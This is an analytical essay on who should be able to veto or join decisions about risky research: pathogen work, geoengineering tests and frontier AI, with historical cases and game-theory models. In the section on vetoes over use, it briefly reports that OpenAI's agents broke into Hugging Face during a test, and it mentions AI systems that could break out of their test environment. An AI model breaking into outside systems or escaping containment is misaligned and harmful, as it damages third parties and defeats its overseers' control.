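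Even for a pandemic, that test has to use expected deaths. For the imaginary laboratory, the expected net loss is 80 lives. If a typical good project saves a net 50 lives, the ratio of harm to benefit is less than two and the majority vote is better. If the laboratory had a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting the same outbreak, the expected toll would be 10,000 and the ratio about 200. The veto would then be better if half of all proposals were harmful, but worse if only a tenth were. The case for a veto is therefore strongest for a small class of experiments in which both the danger and the share of harmful proposals are unusually high.

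The same group can also take very different risks under the two rules. *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption* (2026) considers groups that can take a bet in which they win or lose 10. Under one set of assumptions about the members' attitudes, a group that needed everyone's agreement took the bet only if the chance of winning was at least 73%. If any one member could accept for the group, it took the bet when the chance was at least 11%.

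### When people make the same mistakes

These figures assume that everyone judges independently, which people rarely do. If all five teams rely on one risk assessment, they will be right or wrong together, and the chance that someone goes ahead with the harmful experiment is 10%. If they belong to two schools of thought whose members always agree, it is 19%. If 193 governments all follow the World Health Organization's advice, the chance of a mistaken block likewise drops from 86% to 1%. If they form 20 blocs that each act together, the chance is 18%.

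Shared judgments make both curses milder, but they also make vetoes and votes less useful as protection. If five judges with vetoes each wrongly approve a harmful project one time in ten, and their errors are independent, all five will approve it only once in 100,000 times. If they all rely on the same report, and it is wrong one time in ten, they will approve the project one time in ten, and so will a majority vote. A reader's comment on *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* imagines 90% of a population taking its view of some topic from the same guru. That large majority would reflect only the guru's judgment.

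A veto is most useful when its holder has a different source of information from the other reviewers. A government with its own virologists might catch an error that every American reviewer missed. A government that only repeats the host state's assessment adds almost nothing, and it can still block the work for unrelated reasons.

### What people do in experiments

In *It Only Takes One*, Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024) tested whether people correct for the curse, using eight experiments with 1,518 participants and three supplementary studies with 847. Elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges responded to scenarios in some of these, while members of the public played economic games in others. Everyone who could act had the same goal but different information. One real case Lewis and Allen's team had in mind was the horsepox genome, which a single team synthesised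 and published when others might have held back for fear of helping someone make a weapon.

Baldava's *Unilateralist* rebuilt one of the games as a computer simulation. A prize is equally likely to be in box A or box B. If any player chooses B, the whole group gets B; otherwise it gets A. Each player receives a private hint that is between 51% and 100% reliable, and has to decide how reliable a hint pointing to B must be before acting on it.

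The best threshold is about 75% for a group of three. For a group of fifty it is about 97%, because someone in a group that large will often get a strong but misleading hint. On Baldava's approximation of the original data, people playing for a cent would set a threshold of about 76% in the small group, which is about right, and 77% in the large one, which is far too bold. Raising the prize to a dollar adds about four percentage points to the threshold.

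Lewis and colleagues also found that people sometimes did nothing when acting looked better, because they disliked being solely responsible for a bad result. The tendency to act was usually stronger, but when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high, the fear of responsibility reduced the number of rash decisions. This supports limiting how many institutions can start a dangerous experiment and making sure that each one knows what could go wrong.

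The participants could impose something on a group, so the results may not apply to people who can block it. Fear of blame could easily make officials with a veto too cautious. A minister who approves an experiment that starts a pandemic will be blamed, but hardly anyone will blame a minister for a veto that prevented a vaccine from being developed.

### Sixty years of vetoes in Antarctica

For more than sixty years, any country with decision-making status under the Antarctic Treaty has been able to block a binding measure at the treaty's meetings. In *How to Agree Without Agreeing*, van Elteren and Kleshnina (2026) compared 366 proposals that governments had submitted since 1991. Governments adopted 80% of proposals to revise an existing arrangement at the meeting where they first appeared, but only 38% of proposals for something new. Proposals for something new ended more often in delay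 or a looser agreement than in a recorded failure to agree. They may also have dealt with harder subjects, so the veto may not explain the whole gap.

This record makes the 86% figure look too pessimistic. In van Elteren and Kleshnina's model, a government that dislikes a proposal may still let it pass, because it would lose future cooperation by blocking it. A proposer can also weaken the plan until the least willing member accepts it. Similarly, a host state could add safeguards or promise other countries a share of a vaccine.

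A veto also protects whatever the rules already allow, so it helps non-participants only if the research needs approval. In 2025 the Antarctic Treaty countries revised the management plan for one emperor penguin colony but still disagreed about special protection for the species. If governments needed unanimity to restrict pathogen research, the state with the most dangerous laboratory could block any restrictions.

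*Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (2026) reports a similar trade-off among AI models bargaining on behalf of different constituencies. Deals that harmfully excluded a constituency were 41.7 percentage points less common under a unanimity rule than under majority voting. But in one set of 24 runs, only two changes passed under unanimity, both of which benefited everyone. These results are weak evidence about governments because they come from a small number of games between language models.

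### The review board in Cambridge, Massachusetts

In 1976 Harvard was planning a secure laboratory for recombinant DNA research in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The city council held two packed hearings. At the second, on 7 July, it voted 5 to 4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on the experiments that federal guidelines classed as more dangerous, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* recounts. The council also voted to set up a review board.

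The city manager, James Sullivan, chose the members and explained his reasoning in a letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976). He decided against mixing supporters with opponents, because he expected them to spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. He also decided against a panel of scientists, because the issue had arisen from a dispute among scientists and he thought few of them had an open mind. He picked residents, including a nurse, a structural engineer, a former mayor and a doctor who specialised in infectious diseases. They received the federal guidelines and material from both sides, and could hire consultants, ask for laboratory plans and request reports from the universities' safety committees. Cambridge Day describes them as working like a jury, although none had experience of biology research.

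The board could only advise the council, which held the power through the city's authority over public health. In December the board unanimously recommended that the research continue under the federal guidelines, with extra precautions. Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research* reports that when the council voted the following February, Mayor Alfred Vellucci proposed a complete ban and lost, then joined the other eight councillors in adopting the board's recommendations. The council barred experiments too dangerous for a laboratory at the second-highest security level and created a five-member committee to oversee the rest. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant Molecule Technology* made the federal guidelines binding on every such experiment in the city, whoever paid for it.

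The moratorium held up research for six months, twice as long as originally planned, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Town Gown Relations*. Companies then moved into the city. In 1981, as the biotechnology firm Biogen planned to open there, the council tightened the rules for private firms and made them help pay for enforcement, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA*. Feldman and Lowe (2008) argue in *Consensus from Controversy* that the strictest biosafety ordinance in the country created a surprisingly good environment for business and helped anchor the industry there. Scheffler, in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, also thinks local regulation in the Boston area made commercial biotechnology possible instead of hindering research. Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) would probably have attracted companies anyway, but the rules clearly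 didn't drive them away.

Scientists could evade the ordinance by working elsewhere, and the city could lose track of it. Councillor Barbara Ackerman said that if scientists couldn't do the work in their laboratories, "they'll do it in their basements in Belmont", a nearby town. The Harvard Crimson (1980) reported that a later ordinance, which created the post of health commissioner, had accidentally cancelled the DNA rules, and that city officials hadn't noticed for two years. Vellucci suspected that someone connected with the universities had tampered with the later ordinance. The council passed the rules again.

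### The Saami Council and Harvard's balloon

Harvard's Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx) ended more abruptly. It was meant to measure how particles behave in the upper atmosphere, in case governments ever wanted to use solar geoengineering, according to the Salata Institute's *An Update on SCoPEx*. The team planned a balloon flight for June 2021 near Kiruna, in northern Sweden. The Harvard Crimson reported in *SEAS Sun Blocking Test Flight Postponed* (2021) that the balloon would not have released any particles.

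Harvard had appointed a committee in 2019 to advise on whether and under what conditions SCoPEx could proceed, according to DSG, a non-profit whose director was a member. But nobody had consulted the Sámi, the Indigenous people whose homeland includes Kiruna. The Saami Council, which represents them across four countries, learned of the flight in February 2021 from campaigners against geoengineering, according to *Dimming the midnight sun?* (2023). Later that month, in its *Open letter requesting cancellation of plans for geoengineering related test flights*, the Council warned the committee that the technology carried a risk of catastrophe and complained that nobody had consulted the Sámi or Swedish society. It wanted such research to wait for a worldwide consensus, a condition that would in effect give everyone a veto.

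The Council had no legal power to stop the flight. It appealed to the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which calls for free, prior and informed consent but isn't a treaty. The decision belonged to Harvard and the Swedish Space Corporation, the state-owned company that ran the launch site. They called off the flight at the end of March, a decision the Saami Council's *Petition* describes as joint. The Council then wrote to Harvard asking it to abandon SCoPEx altogether, and more than 30 Indigenous organisations signed the letter. In late 2023 the researchers said they intended to suspend the project, according to the SCoPEx Advisory Committee (2024), and Harvard announced its cancellation the following March. It is hard to tell how much the Council's campaign contributed to that later decision.

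A balloon carrying instruments threatened almost nobody, so stopping the flight was a mistake if only its own danger counts. But the Sámi leaders were objecting to what the research might lead to. Åsa Larsson Blind, the Council's vice president, said they had reacted "instinctively" against an idea that conflicted with their belief that people should adapt to nature. Indigenous groups have also learned to object early, because governments and companies rarely abandon a project after spending heavily on it, and it may be too late to stop a programme by the time its experiments are large enough to be dangerous.

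Asking first might have led to a different result. Australian researchers who tested cloud brightening near the Great Barrier Reef got the consent of a local Indigenous organisation, which sent an observer. But consent doesn't always prevent opposition. An entrepreneur who put iron into the ocean off Haida Gwaii, in western Canada, had the approval of one of the islands' two band councils, yet many Haida people rejected the project.

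Members of the Harvard committee later argued in *Do Small Outdoor Geoengineering Experiments Require Governance?* that setting standard rules in advance could reduce such conflicts. In 2022 a start-up called Make Sunsets released balloons containing sulphur dioxide in Mexico without asking the government, which announced a ban the following January. The Sámi could influence Harvard because Harvard had published its plans and cared about its reputation.

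### Mice on Nantucket and mosquitoes in Burkina Faso

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, began his Mice Against Ticks project in 2016 by asking residents of Nantucket and Martha's Vineyard, two islands off Massachusetts, whether they wanted it. Ticks often pick up Lyme disease from white-footed mice, so he proposed releasing mice with an inherited resistance to the infection. The project would go ahead only if the islanders agreed.

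State and federal regulators would have to approve any release of the engineered mice, but residents have a veto only because the scientists promised them one. Residents heard about the plan at public meetings before the team had engineered any mice, and local steering committees followed the work. They helped choose what kind of resistance the scientists would pursue, and their preference for using only mouse DNA led the team to rule out a gene drive. The team also planned to run trials on smaller islands first. It does not seem to have released any mice so far, partly because engineering them has proved difficult.

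This is probably the best example of a veto improving a project, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The islanders suffer from Lyme disease, so they would get the benefit as well as face the risk. The nurse in Peru has no such reason to accept risky research in Boston.

Target Malaria, a research group led from Imperial College London with major funding from the Gates Foundation, had worked with scientists in Burkina Faso since 2012. Malaria kills roughly 16,000 people a year there. The group eventually wanted to use gene drives to reduce the number of malaria mosquitoes, but the mosquitoes it released did not carry them. It first released sterile males, in 2019. In its second release, on 11 August 2025, it used males whose offspring would be mostly male. The national biosafety agency had approved the second release, and the group had sought the agreement of the village where it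 took place.

Eleven days later the research ministry ordered the whole project to stop and the scientists to destroy their samples. Officials had already sealed the buildings that held the mosquitoes. As the host state, Burkina Faso had the authority to do this. Its government had access to its own regulator's assessment and years of information about the project. Local campaigners had long warned that the ecological effects were unpredictable and objected to foreign control of the research. False rumours had also spread online. The ministry gave little public explanation, so outsiders can't tell whether officials had found a danger the regulator had missed or were responding to political pressure.

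In this case a veto overruled the villagers closest to the experiment. The country was under military rule, so voters could not remove the people who made the decision. If the finished technology could prevent even a tenth of the country's malaria deaths, each year of delay would mean about 1,600 more deaths. But nobody knew whether it would work, and people who want poorer countries to have more control over foreign research can't object every time a country uses that control.

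Most of these experiments carried only local risks. The balloon threatened almost nobody, the mice would have lived on islands, and the mosquitoes lacked the gene drive that could have spread their changes across a continent, though some critics in the 1970s feared an epidemic that would spread beyond Cambridge. Only a few bodies could stop each project. If three bodies hold vetoes and each wrongly blocks a good project 1% of the time, the chance that at least one of them blocks it is about 3%. The four cases are therefore some evidence about vetoes in a city or a small state, but very little about giving a veto to each of 193 governments.

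### Narrower vetoes

A government can keep some of a veto's protection, with fewer mistaken refusals, by limiting when people can use the veto and what it covers.

The simplest way to limit a veto is to make it expire. Cambridge's first moratorium had an end date, and the board used the pause to study the evidence. If a refusal lapses after a year, a government that objected by mistake can let it expire without admitting the mistake. But with 193 states holding vetoes, a different one might object each year. If each state independently had a 1% chance of wrongly objecting to each attempt, a good project would need about seven attempts on average to get through.

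Vetoes could also be limited by subject. Cambridge banned the experiments it considered most dangerous and let the others continue. Countries could likewise have a veto only over work that might start a pandemic, which would leave nearly all biology research unaffected. They would then argue over which work meets that definition, as American scientists already do over the July 2026 policy.

The timing of a veto also matters. On Nantucket, residents could change the design before anyone had built it, when changes took little work. In Burkina Faso, the government stopped a project after thirteen years of work. But early on, people know less about what they are refusing. One compromise would let affected people set conditions at the start and keep the power to refuse until just before the first dangerous step.

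The rules could also require anyone who uses a veto to give written reasons for it to be valid. If this prevented four-fifths of mistaken refusals, cutting each state's error rate from 1% to 0.2%, the chance that at least one of 193 states would block a good project would fall from 86% to 32%. A panel could reject reasons that have nothing to do with the research, such as a trade dispute. But a panel of scientists might also dismiss an objection like the Saami Council's, which was mainly about how people should treat nature.

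Finally, other states could have the power to override a refusal. If a veto stood only when at least five of the 193 states objected, the chance of wrongly blocking a good project would be about 5%. A project would still need 189 states to accept it, which is a very high supermajority. A truly dangerous experiment should still attract five objections quite easily. The people most likely to lose out are in a few small countries with an unusual risk, such as three island states where an outbreak would overwhelm the only hospitals. Requiring only two objectors, both with written reasons, would protect them better and keep the error rate to about 6%.

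### A veto over use but not over research

*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proposes a veto with several of these limits to keep AI research out of abusive military and surveillance systems. The veto would cover the transfer and deployment of a technology, but not research or publication. A university committee could use it only for dangers defined in advance, such as autonomous weapons without meaningful human control.

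The proposed model committee would have three researchers, two ethics or policy experts, two community representatives and a lawyer. Any committee member, any faculty member or an outside community representative could ask for a review. The committee would have 30 days to decide, and five of the eight members would have to support a veto. It would publish its reasons and reconsider each veto every year, and researchers could appeal to a separate board.

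These rules address some of the usual complaints about vetoes, because no single member could block a project and a mistake wouldn't last forever. Sahoo and colleagues admit that a hostile government could take over such a committee and use it to suppress inconvenient research, but they think the safeguards reduce that danger and that having no constraints is worse. They also argue that vulnerable communities should hold the veto themselves, yet their model committee gives those communities only two of eight votes. The proposal is inconsistent about publication too, because one of its sample grant conditions would require the committee to review some research before researchers could publish it.

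A veto over use comes too late when the research itself is dangerous. A virus can escape from a laboratory before anybody has decided how to use the results. The disaster feared from a particle collider would happen during the experiment, so a veto over later use wouldn't stop it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so a veto over transfer or deployment wouldn't have prevented the break-in. Even if the committee's powers covered research, it would act only on credible, documented risks, and excluding speculative ones could rule out many catastrophic tail risks.

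The proposal suits solar geoengineering better, because a balloon flight that releases nothing is almost harmless, while cooling the whole planet could hurt people everywhere. With a dependable veto over deployment, the Saami Council might have had less reason to fight the first test. But it would have had to trust governments to respect its refusal after spending billions on the technology.

Sahoo and colleagues note that nuclear controls restrict uranium enrichment but not uranium chemistry, a distinction that could still help with dangerous experiments. For pathogens, a similar rule would leave most virology free but require approval before a laboratory creates a strain that could start a pandemic. For AI, it might require approval before a company trains or tests a system that could break out of its test environment. In both cases, the people with the veto would have to use it before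 the experiment, when the evidence of danger may be weakest.

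## Whether affected countries can be left out

A few powerful governments could agree to go ahead with a project and leave out any country whose help they don't need and whose opposition they can withstand, but they don't always gain by excluding others. Economists have studied this most closely for solar geoengineering, using computer models and experiments in which people played for money.

### Why a coalition stays small

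In *Strategic incentives for climate geoengineering coalitions to exclude broad participation*, Ricke, Caldeira and Moreno-Cruz (2013) treated the climate as a thermostat that governments bargain over. They thought world powers would intervene if a small country tried to cool the planet in a way that harmed them, but that a strong enough coalition might succeed. In *Turning the Global Thermostat*, Rickels, Quaas and colleagues (2018), two of whom had worked on the earlier study, explain that a coalition counted as strong enough if it had at least half the world's population or half its economic output.

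The model has three parts:

1. Climate simulations show how each amount of cooling would change temperature and rainfall in 22 regions. The effects are uneven, so regions prefer different amounts.
2. A region loses when its climate departs from today's. The loss grows with the square of the departure, so a change twice as large does four times the damage.
3. The coalition chooses the amount that is best for its members as a group. Outsiders can't do any cooling of their own, and can't join unless the members let them.

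Suppose five equally powerful countries want 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 units of cooling. Each country's loss is the square of the gap between what it wants and what it gets, and any three are strong enough to act. If the three that want the most form a group, they choose 8 units and have losses of 4, 0 and 4. Admitting the country that wants 4 units would lower the group's best level to 7 and raise the founders' combined loss from 8 to 11. The newcomer's loss would fall from 16 to 9, so it wants to join, but the founders want to keep it out. All five together would choose 6 units. Compared with that, excluding two countries lowers the founders' combined loss by 12 and raises the outsiders' by 32.

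Agreements to cut emissions create the opposite incentive. Their members want more countries to join and share the burden, while each outsider is tempted to stay out and benefit without contributing. Caldeira didn't think his result justified exclusion, and argued in the press release *Geoengineering by coalition* (2013) that geoengineering coalitions should stay open to everyone who wants a voice.

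But being left out doesn't always make a country worse off. In the example, the country that wants 6 units would do better to form a coalition with the two on either side of it, because the three would choose exactly 6. The countries that want 2 and 10 would be left out, but they would lose no more than they would in a coalition of all five. A country suffers most from exclusion when every member wants something different from what it wants.

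Rickels and colleagues point out that regions in the 2013 study wanted similar amounts of cooling, so coalition members gained little by keeping others out. The study assumed that today's climate was best for everyone. They replace that assumption with economic estimates, under which output peaks at an average temperature of about 14°C. Canada and Russia can then gain from some warming, while hot countries may want a great deal of cooling. They still expect a coalition to settle near the amount of cooling that is best for the world economy, because only that would leave enough gains to compensate the losers. But their measure adds up national output, so a disaster for a poor country barely affects the total.

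Pezzoli, Emmerling and Tavoni (2023), in *SRM on the table*, let coalitions decide on emission cuts as well as cooling. They examined 1,853 coalitions that only just met the threshold for acting, which was half the world's output. For one set of assumptions, they tried adding outsiders one at a time, in 16,362 extra model runs, and found that no coalition had an incentive to grow. But even if one departure would end all cooperation, only 27% to 36% of the coalitions were stable, depending on how harmful the particles were. In the model, Canada often refused to join hot countries that wanted a lot of cooling.

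If a coalition is only just strong enough to act, losing any member would stop it, so each member has a veto in practice. Leaving out most of the world therefore means that fewer countries hold vetoes, not that there are none.

Which countries are included may matter more than how many. In *Identifying stable and effective solar geoengineering coalitions*, Andreoni, Chiani and colleagues ran 1,833 scenarios with coalitions of up to four countries. Their preliminary results suggest that a small group can do nearly as well for the world as full cooperation if it includes countries from the global South. Groups centred just north of the equator did best. A tropical country left out of such a group might still get roughly the climate it wanted because a neighbour with similar interests was in it.

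### How far the model fits pathogens and AI

The assumptions that the work harms outsiders and that insiders can pay for it without outside help hold in all three fields. Most of the other assumptions need changing.

| | Solar geoengineering | Pathogen research | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can go ahead | A coalition strong enough to resist opposition | One laboratory, if its host state allows it | A few companies, if their host states allow it |
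| What governments disagree about | How much to cool | How much risk to take, and who gets the vaccines | How much risk to take, and who gets the technology |
| Why insiders might exclude others | To keep the climate they prefer | To avoid delay and protect secrets | To keep a commercial or military lead |
| Why they might need others | To avoid retaliation | For virus samples, and to stop risky work elsewhere | For materials and customers, and to stop risky work elsewhere |

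Governments don't disagree over how severe a pandemic should be, because none of them wants one. A host state also doesn't need a coalition representing half the world's output to approve an experiment, so it can leave Peru out of the decision by acting alone.

Governments that try to stop research can also have a reason to include other countries rather than exclude them. If ten countries ban an experiment and a laboratory in an eleventh carries it out, the resulting pandemic can still reach all ten, so they have good reason to recruit the eleventh, as with emissions. AI creates incentives both to include and to exclude, because governments that want to slow a dangerous race need every serious competitor to join, while those that want to win it gain by keeping the best systems to themselves.

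### What happened when people played the game

*Solar geoengineering may lead to excessive cooling and high strategic uncertainty* (Abatayo, Bosetti and colleagues, 2020) tested whether the player who wants the most cooling imposes it on everyone, as Weitzman had predicted. The researchers recruited 144 students at the University of Bologna and put them in teams of two, each standing for a country. They never mentioned the climate to the students.

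In the main part of the experiment, six teams played together for 15 rounds. Two wanted a total of 2 units of "production", two wanted 6 and two wanted 10. Every team started each round with 150 tokens and chose how much to produce. If a team produced *g*, all six together produced *G*, and the team's ideal total was *G\**, it earned:

150 − 4 × |*g*| − 10 × |*G* − *G\**|

The vertical bars mean the size of a number, ignoring any minus sign. Each team paid 4 tokens for every unit it produced and lost 10 tokens for every unit the total was above or below its ideal. The teams that wanted a total of 10 therefore had a reason to keep producing until the total reached 10, even if no other team helped. The best total for all six teams together was 6.

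Half the groups could only add to the total, while the other half could also subtract from it, as a country might by releasing something that warms the planet. This table gives average earnings per round, with predictions that assume teams split the work equally with others that have the same ideal.

| Total the team wanted | Adding only: predicted | Adding only: actual | With subtracting: predicted | With subtracting: actual |
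|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70 | 70 | 50 | 33 |
| 6 | 110 | 109 | 138 | 67 |
| 10 | 130 | 115 | 50 | 23 |

When teams could only add, the average total was 9.8, very close to what the keenest teams wanted. Those teams did 86% of the work. Together, the six teams earned 82% of the maximum possible.

When teams could also subtract, the average total was 5.97, almost exactly the best level of 6, but totals varied widely. The total was exactly 6 in only 4.4% of cases, zero or below in about 23%, and at least 15 in about 16%. Joint earnings fell to 34% of the maximum, about half what theory predicted. Teams lost some tokens by cancelling out one another's efforts, and twice as many because they couldn't predict what the others would do. Even the teams in the middle, which should have benefited most, ended up worse off.

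Unlike the students in different teams, real governments can talk to each other before they act. Governments also have far more to lose, and might be more careful. But the students knew exactly what each unit would do and what everybody wanted, and no government would know that about the climate. The swings were much smaller with only two teams, so some of the trouble came simply from the number of teams.

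### How the power to counteract changes a bargain

The game also shows why a country might want the power to undo a project even if it hopes never to use it. Suppose there are only two teams, one that wants 2 units and one that wants 10. If they can only add units, the second team produces 10 and earns 110 tokens, while the first earns 70. Together they would earn more if the first team produced 2 and the second produced none, which would give the first 142 and the second 70. But the second team would then earn 40 less, so it would want at least 40 tokens in return for agreeing.

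If the first team can subtract from the total, theory predicts that the second will produce its maximum of 15 and the first will cancel 13, leaving 2. The first team would then earn 98 and the second 10. The second team should now accept the same deal, which earns it 70, without being paid to do so. The first team has this bargaining power because it can counteract the second, even though it has no veto.

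That helps only if they reach a deal before they start fighting. Heyen, Horton and Moreno-Cruz (2018) studied this choice between a clash and cooperation in *Strategic implications of counter-geoengineering*. Finus and Furini (2022), in *Global Climate Governance in the Light of Geoengineering*, summarise the result as either joint deployment or an escalating contest, though they find the scenario far-fetched. They also criticise the 2013 coalition study for assuming that outsiders can't act alone, because that assumption removes the problem a coalition would have to solve.

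Paying for restraint would be less dangerous. Ghidoni, Abatayo and colleagues tested this in *Governing Climate Geoengineering* (2023), using the version where teams could only add to the total. In a group of six, reducing the total from 10 to 6 would cost the two keenest teams 64 tokens and give the other four 160, so the four could have compensated the two and still come out ahead. Yet under the simpler of two payment schemes, payments happened only 28% of the time in groups of six, compared with 48% in pairs. Many offers were too poor for one side or the other, and teams also passed up some good ones.

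A country without cooling technology has other ways to resist. *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection* (2025) distinguishes the technical ability to get particles to the right place from the ability to overcome other states' opposition. According to a post from Climate Strategies, countries would probably fail if they tried to cool the planet against the objections of key states, which could respond with sanctions, diplomatic isolation or cyberattacks. The threat of such responses gives countries a reason to address key states' objections before they start cooling, but Peru probably isn't a key state and so wouldn't have this protection.

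Nobody can cancel out an escaped virus by releasing something else. A government could prepare vaccines, which would reduce the harm but put no pressure on the laboratory. It could try to sabotage another country's AI project, but that might start a war. For most countries, withholding something the researchers need is a safer form of pressure.

### Indonesia's flu samples

For decades, countries had sent flu viruses for free to a network of laboratories run by the World Health Organization (WHO). The laboratories tracked how the viruses were changing and passed suitable strains to vaccine companies. By early 2007, bird flu had killed more than 60 people in Indonesia. The Indonesian government learned that an Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian virus without asking, and it expected that Indonesians could not afford such vaccines in a pandemic.

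Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples abroad. The health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, argued that the country had sovereign rights over viruses found on its territory. Indonesia had no veto over vaccine research and no seat on any company's board, but without its samples, scientists abroad could not tell whether bird flu was becoming more dangerous or whether their vaccines would still work.

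After four years of talks, WHO's member states adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in May 2011. Countries agreed to share flu viruses that might cause a pandemic. In return, companies that use WHO's virus-sharing network pay half its running costs, and vaccine makers that receive samples sign contracts with WHO, which are binding even though the framework isn't a treaty. The vaccine makers choose commitments from a list, such as donating at least a tenth of their pandemic vaccine as they produce it, or reserving a tenth for WHO at affordable prices.

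Indonesia won this with the support of other developing countries. The 2009 swine flu pandemic also helped their case, because rich countries had already reserved most of the vaccine. The refusal was risky, because if bird flu had started spreading easily between people while Indonesia was withholding samples, its own citizens would probably have been among the first to die.

The framework gives poorer countries a claim on vaccines but no control over dangerous experiments. Fouchier's bird flu research, which caused an international argument later in 2011, used a virus from Indonesia, but Indonesia had no right to approve or stop the work. Indonesia's leverage may also be weakening, because companies can do more and more with a published genetic sequence. The pandemic agreement that WHO members adopted in 2025 is meant to cover other pathogens with a similar exchange of samples for benefits,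 but governments left the details to a separate annex.

### AI at the United Nations in September 2026

A similar argument about AI was prominent at the UN's annual meeting of world leaders. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), 128 of the 194 statements in the main debate mentioned AI, up from only five statements four years earlier.

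On 21 September, Finland and Norway launched a joint statement on frontier AI with other *middle powers*, countries that have some influence but can't rival the United States or China. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) gives Norway's figure of 22 supporting leaders, while the newsletter Global Dispatches counted about 26 countries, including Kenya. The supporters wanted companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They also wanted governments to share reports of serious incidents and to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, support verification and convene states when AI passed certain capability thresholds.

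Many other governments mainly wanted access to the technology. Bangladesh asked for technology transfer, training and affordable prices. South Korea proposed a global AI hub so that every country would get the basic benefits. Nigeria's vice president said his country refused to surrender its technological future "to paranoia". Gaining access would not necessarily give these governments any influence over future dangerous experiments.

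Others asked for a say, including Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, who said that every state should have the opportunity to shape the rules because AI will affect them all. South Africa wanted the same for Africa. The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026) quotes the Democratic Republic of the Congo's foreign minister objecting to standards that developing countries had too little part in writing. Both African governments also mentioned their minerals. Congo produces most of the world's cobalt, so it might hope to bargain as Indonesia did. But it would have less leverage, because chipmakers and battery makers can stockpile cobalt or use less of it, while nobody could stockpile strains of bird flu that had not yet emerged.

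Hardly anyone asked for the power to stop development. The middle powers came closest, but an institution that can convene states can't order a company to halt. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, went much further on behalf of the Future of Life Institute. He wanted every country to require companies to get a licence before developing AI systems, to halt work on the most dangerous capabilities, and to bar from its market any company that fails basic safety requirements. A country could bar companies from its market without anyone's permission, but the effect would depend on the size of that market. An American company would lose little if Peru banned its products, while a ban by the whole European Union would cost it far more.

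These demands can conflict, because a pause in development might protect people everywhere but leave the most advanced systems with the few countries that already have them. Pakistan's foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, took calls to slow down seriously but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". His worry resembles the coalition model, in which members who have what they want gain by keeping everyone else out. Argentina and India were wary for other reasons. Argentina's president opposed any regulation in advance, and India's foreign minister defended each nation's right to develop its own models.

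Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told the Security Council on 23 September that "the most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", according to Hürriyet Daily News (2026). He wanted publicly accountable governments to help shape those decisions. But a decision made by a company in San Francisco and officials in Washington would be consistent with this, even if people in countries such as Peru had no say. Dario Amodei of Anthropic was more specific, asking for common testing standards, verification and international reports of serious incidents.

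The American government opposed a global regulator. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and wanted countries to build their own expertise and share good practice. President Trump had told the General Assembly that whoever wins superintelligence wins. China's ambassador called for stronger regulation and more cooperation across borders. Neither the joint statement nor the speeches could bind the United States, and most of the leading companies are American. The middle powers can still set rules for products sold in their own countries. This gives them influence, but the rules would come too late if the danger lies in building the system.

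### Starting with a few countries

The Center on International Cooperation describes three sets of talks happening at once: one within coalitions of like-minded states, one between the United States and China on a narrow deal about AI incidents, and a slower one at the UN that is open to everyone. Supporters of talks with fewer participants would let those who can build the most dangerous systems agree first and bring in the rest later.

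Speed can be worth a lot. Suppose a technology carries a 1% chance of catastrophe each year until governments agree on controls. A few capable states could reach an agreement in one year that removes 80% of the risk. Talks among all 193 UN members would take five years and remove 95%. Over ten years, adding up the yearly risks gives:

- Small agreement: 1% + 9 × 0.2% = 2.8%
- Universal agreement: 5% + 5 × 0.05% = 5.25%
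- Small agreement that widens after five years: 1% + 4 × 0.2% + 5 × 0.05% = 2.05%

On these numbers, even a small agreement that never adds members is safer for about 26 years. A person in a country left out of the agreement should prefer it too, at least if she cares only about safety.

The 80% reduction in risk is doubtful because a few powerful states will more readily remove the risks they fear, such as theft by terrorists or a rival's secret project, than those they profit from. If their agreement removed only 20% of the risk, the ten-year total would be 8.2%, and waiting for everyone would be safer. The small agreement therefore serves outsiders well when insiders fear roughly the same things they do. That is plausible for an AI system nobody can control, which would threaten China and the United States as much as Peru, but less so for geoengineering, where the insiders may want a different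 climate from everyone else.

A small agreement can also take in new members without giving them equal control. In July 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union met in Moscow and in less than two weeks finished a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. More than 100 countries later signed it, and people everywhere benefited from less fallout. But France and China, which were developing their own weapons, refused to join and carried out tests in the atmosphere. The treaty also gave its three founders a veto over any amendment. In 1988 Peru and five other countries proposed extending the ban to underground tests. A conference considered the proposal in 1991, but the United States and Britain opposed it and it failed.

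Whether the founders will share control depends on what they would lose. States that have agreed to stop a dangerous kind of research want more members, because the work could continue in any country outside the agreement. States that jointly hold a valuable technology have much less reason to keep a promise to admit others, so outsiders would be wise to get the terms in writing before they support the arrangement. Those terms could include a date for opening membership, published conditions for joining, and no permanent veto for the founders over later changes. The founders could also send outsiders their incident reports from the first day, which would be a small burden and wouldn't slow the talks.
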